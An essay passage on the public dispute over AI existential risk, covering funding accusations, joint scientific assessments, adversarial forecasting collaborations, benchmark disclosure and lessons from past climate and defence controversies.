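Critics make a matching accusation against the people who warn about AI, and some direct it at AI companies. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that large firms were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with free models, according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies draw attention away from today's problems by talking about future ones.

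The other version blames philanthropists, who do fund AI safety work. LawZero raised nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that safety groups were also backing videos by online influencers. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) concludes that the side asking for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

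Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have replied that their fears are sincere and not marketing. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected their replies on video, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. A video can't prove sincerity, and Palisade chose whom to film. Some of the researchers still work in the laboratories they were criticising, which is stronger evidence. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI, for example, said that the leading laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". People in the safety camp also disagree too much for a few donors to have created it. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition whose members disagree over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

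The timing is evidence against the charge that money bought either side's opinions. Hooker and Narayanan were publicly sceptical in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and Bengio was publicly worried two years before he had LawZero's donors. As with Exxon and the Marshall Institute, donors probably found people who already agreed with them and helped them to be heard. Donors still matter because they decide which questions have full-time researchers. But donors' money can't easily explain why about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whom the project found through the field's main publications, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

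### Assessments that record disagreement

Governments can ask both camps to write one report together. The *International AI Safety Report* is already written this way, and the United Nations now has a panel of 40 scientists and other experts from every region. The panel's first report, of 1 July 2026, covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the panel has a scientific role, not a regulatory one, and called for stronger independent evaluation.

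The evidence for joint assessments comes from history. The IPCC's reports gave governments a common text to negotiate over, though they didn't end the argument. But a text that everyone signs can hide what the members thought, and historians are still arguing about Nierenberg's 1983 committee for that reason. An AI panel could avoid this by printing signed minority views. It could also appoint leaders from both camps. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who also considers the risks too high. Even if both reports are fair, sceptics can easily dismiss them as the work of one camp. Appointing a sceptical AI scientist as co-chair would do more to answer that objection than adding another paragraph on uncertainty.

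Assessments also need a way to express ignorance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests giving a lower and an upper bound on a probability instead of a single number. If you know that one face of a die has a star and two do not, but the other three are hidden, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET calls "belief", and at most 4/6, which it calls "plausibility". A single estimate of 1/3 may be reasonable, but it hides how little you know. For AI the range might be very wide, which would frustrate ministers but would at least show them whether experts disagree about evidence or have hardly any.

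### Putting opponents in one room

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct method, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Over several months they examined each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

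Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Measured in odds, the gap is

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) ≈ 208

To agree with the concerned group, a sceptic would therefore need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. No single test result before 2030 is likely to be that strong. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind within a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40.

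The exercise was still useful because it made one popular explanation unlikely, that neither side has heard the other's case. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used computer analysis of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and similarly found that the speakers differed mainly over causes and forecasts, not morals. But the sceptics in Rosenberg's study were mostly generalists, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI researchers who disagree spent months on the same task.

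Scholars in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and 41 per cent called it complicated, including some who had learned when each theory held. Opponents may also agree only on tests that matter little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between rival theorists of consciousness, warns that such compromises may test only a peripheral prediction.

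### Tests and scores

Researchers who can't agree about 2100 can still agree on how to measure today's systems. Outside evaluators are better placed to do the measuring than the companies, provided they say who pays them. BusinessGhana's *Databricks Perplexity co founder pledges 100M on new fund for AI researchers* reports that Epoch, a research organisation, drew criticism when it revealed that OpenAI had supported one of its benchmarks, which OpenAI used to present a new model. The scores may have been sound, but the late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt them.

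The choice of test also affects the answer. STABL's founders say AI has improved rapidly on tasks that a computer can mark and much less on long, open-ended ones. A worried researcher can cite real results from the first kind and a sceptic can cite real results from the second, much as the Marshall Institute's founders did with one of Hansen's curves. If the two camps agreed on a set of tests beforehand and published every result, neither could later pick only the tests that suited it.

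Forecasts can be scored too. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event a 9.7 per cent chance and then sees it happen scores

(1 − 0.097)² = 0.82

Superforecasters gave that probability to AI benchmark advances that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute exercise. Specialists had underestimated progress too. This is a reason to give the sceptics' 0.12 per cent somewhat less weight, since superforecasters made up most of that group. But the sceptics could still be right that people will keep AI under control, even if they misjudge how fast it improves.

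### Lessons from the older disputes

Researchers should correct a mistake where they made it, with the old figure beside the new one. Garwin corrected the UCS's satellite count at a Senate hearing, and a popular magazine was still printing the old number months later. The Forecasting Research Institute set a better example by correcting its report on rapid AI progress itself after a reader found a flaw in it.

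They should also publish findings and policy advice separately. The APS Council put its advice on SDI on the same page as its study group's results, and most of the group protested. At the launch of the UN panel's report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Urging governments to act is a politician's job. Ressa told UN News that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*. Her remark is riskier because she speaks for the scientists as well as for herself.

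The organisers of an assessment should set and publish its review rules before anyone has a reason to attack them. In 1995 the IPCC had no rule about when an accepted chapter became final, which let Seitz describe a revision as corruption. AI panels can decide now when a chapter becomes final, and publish reviewers' comments with the authors' answers.

Anyone who collects signatures should check them and say how many people had the chance to sign. Robinson listed his signers without their employers, so outsiders couldn't tell how many were climate researchers. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, did better by listing each signer's position and separating "AI Scientists" from "Other Notable Figures". The wording matters as much as the names, because people with different fears can endorse the same statement. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both endorsed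 a declaration of AI policy priorities that included "Keeping Humans In Charge", but the Inquirer noted that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

### Is there time for this?

People who expect a disaster soon can object that scientists may not have time to wait for reviewers. Semafor reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now sees a risk of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns more generally, in its *Preliminary Report*, that governments may get conclusive evidence only after the chance to act has passed.

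But most of these practices take little time. Checking a list of names takes days, and publishing a correction or moving policy advice to a separate page takes less. The NAS Council answered the Oregon Petition within weeks. Haste can also weaken a warning. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying "the consensus is that the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". He may be right about the danger, but surveys don't show such a consensus. Only about a third of AI Impacts' respondents wanted slower development, though some may have changed their minds since. Coxon could have given the same warning just as quickly as his own opinion.

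The objection applies much more strongly to adversarial collaboration, which takes months and has changed few minds, and to annual assessments. The UN panel's next full report is due for a meeting in May 2027. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which are more likely to be useful than the full report if Christiano's fears are justified.
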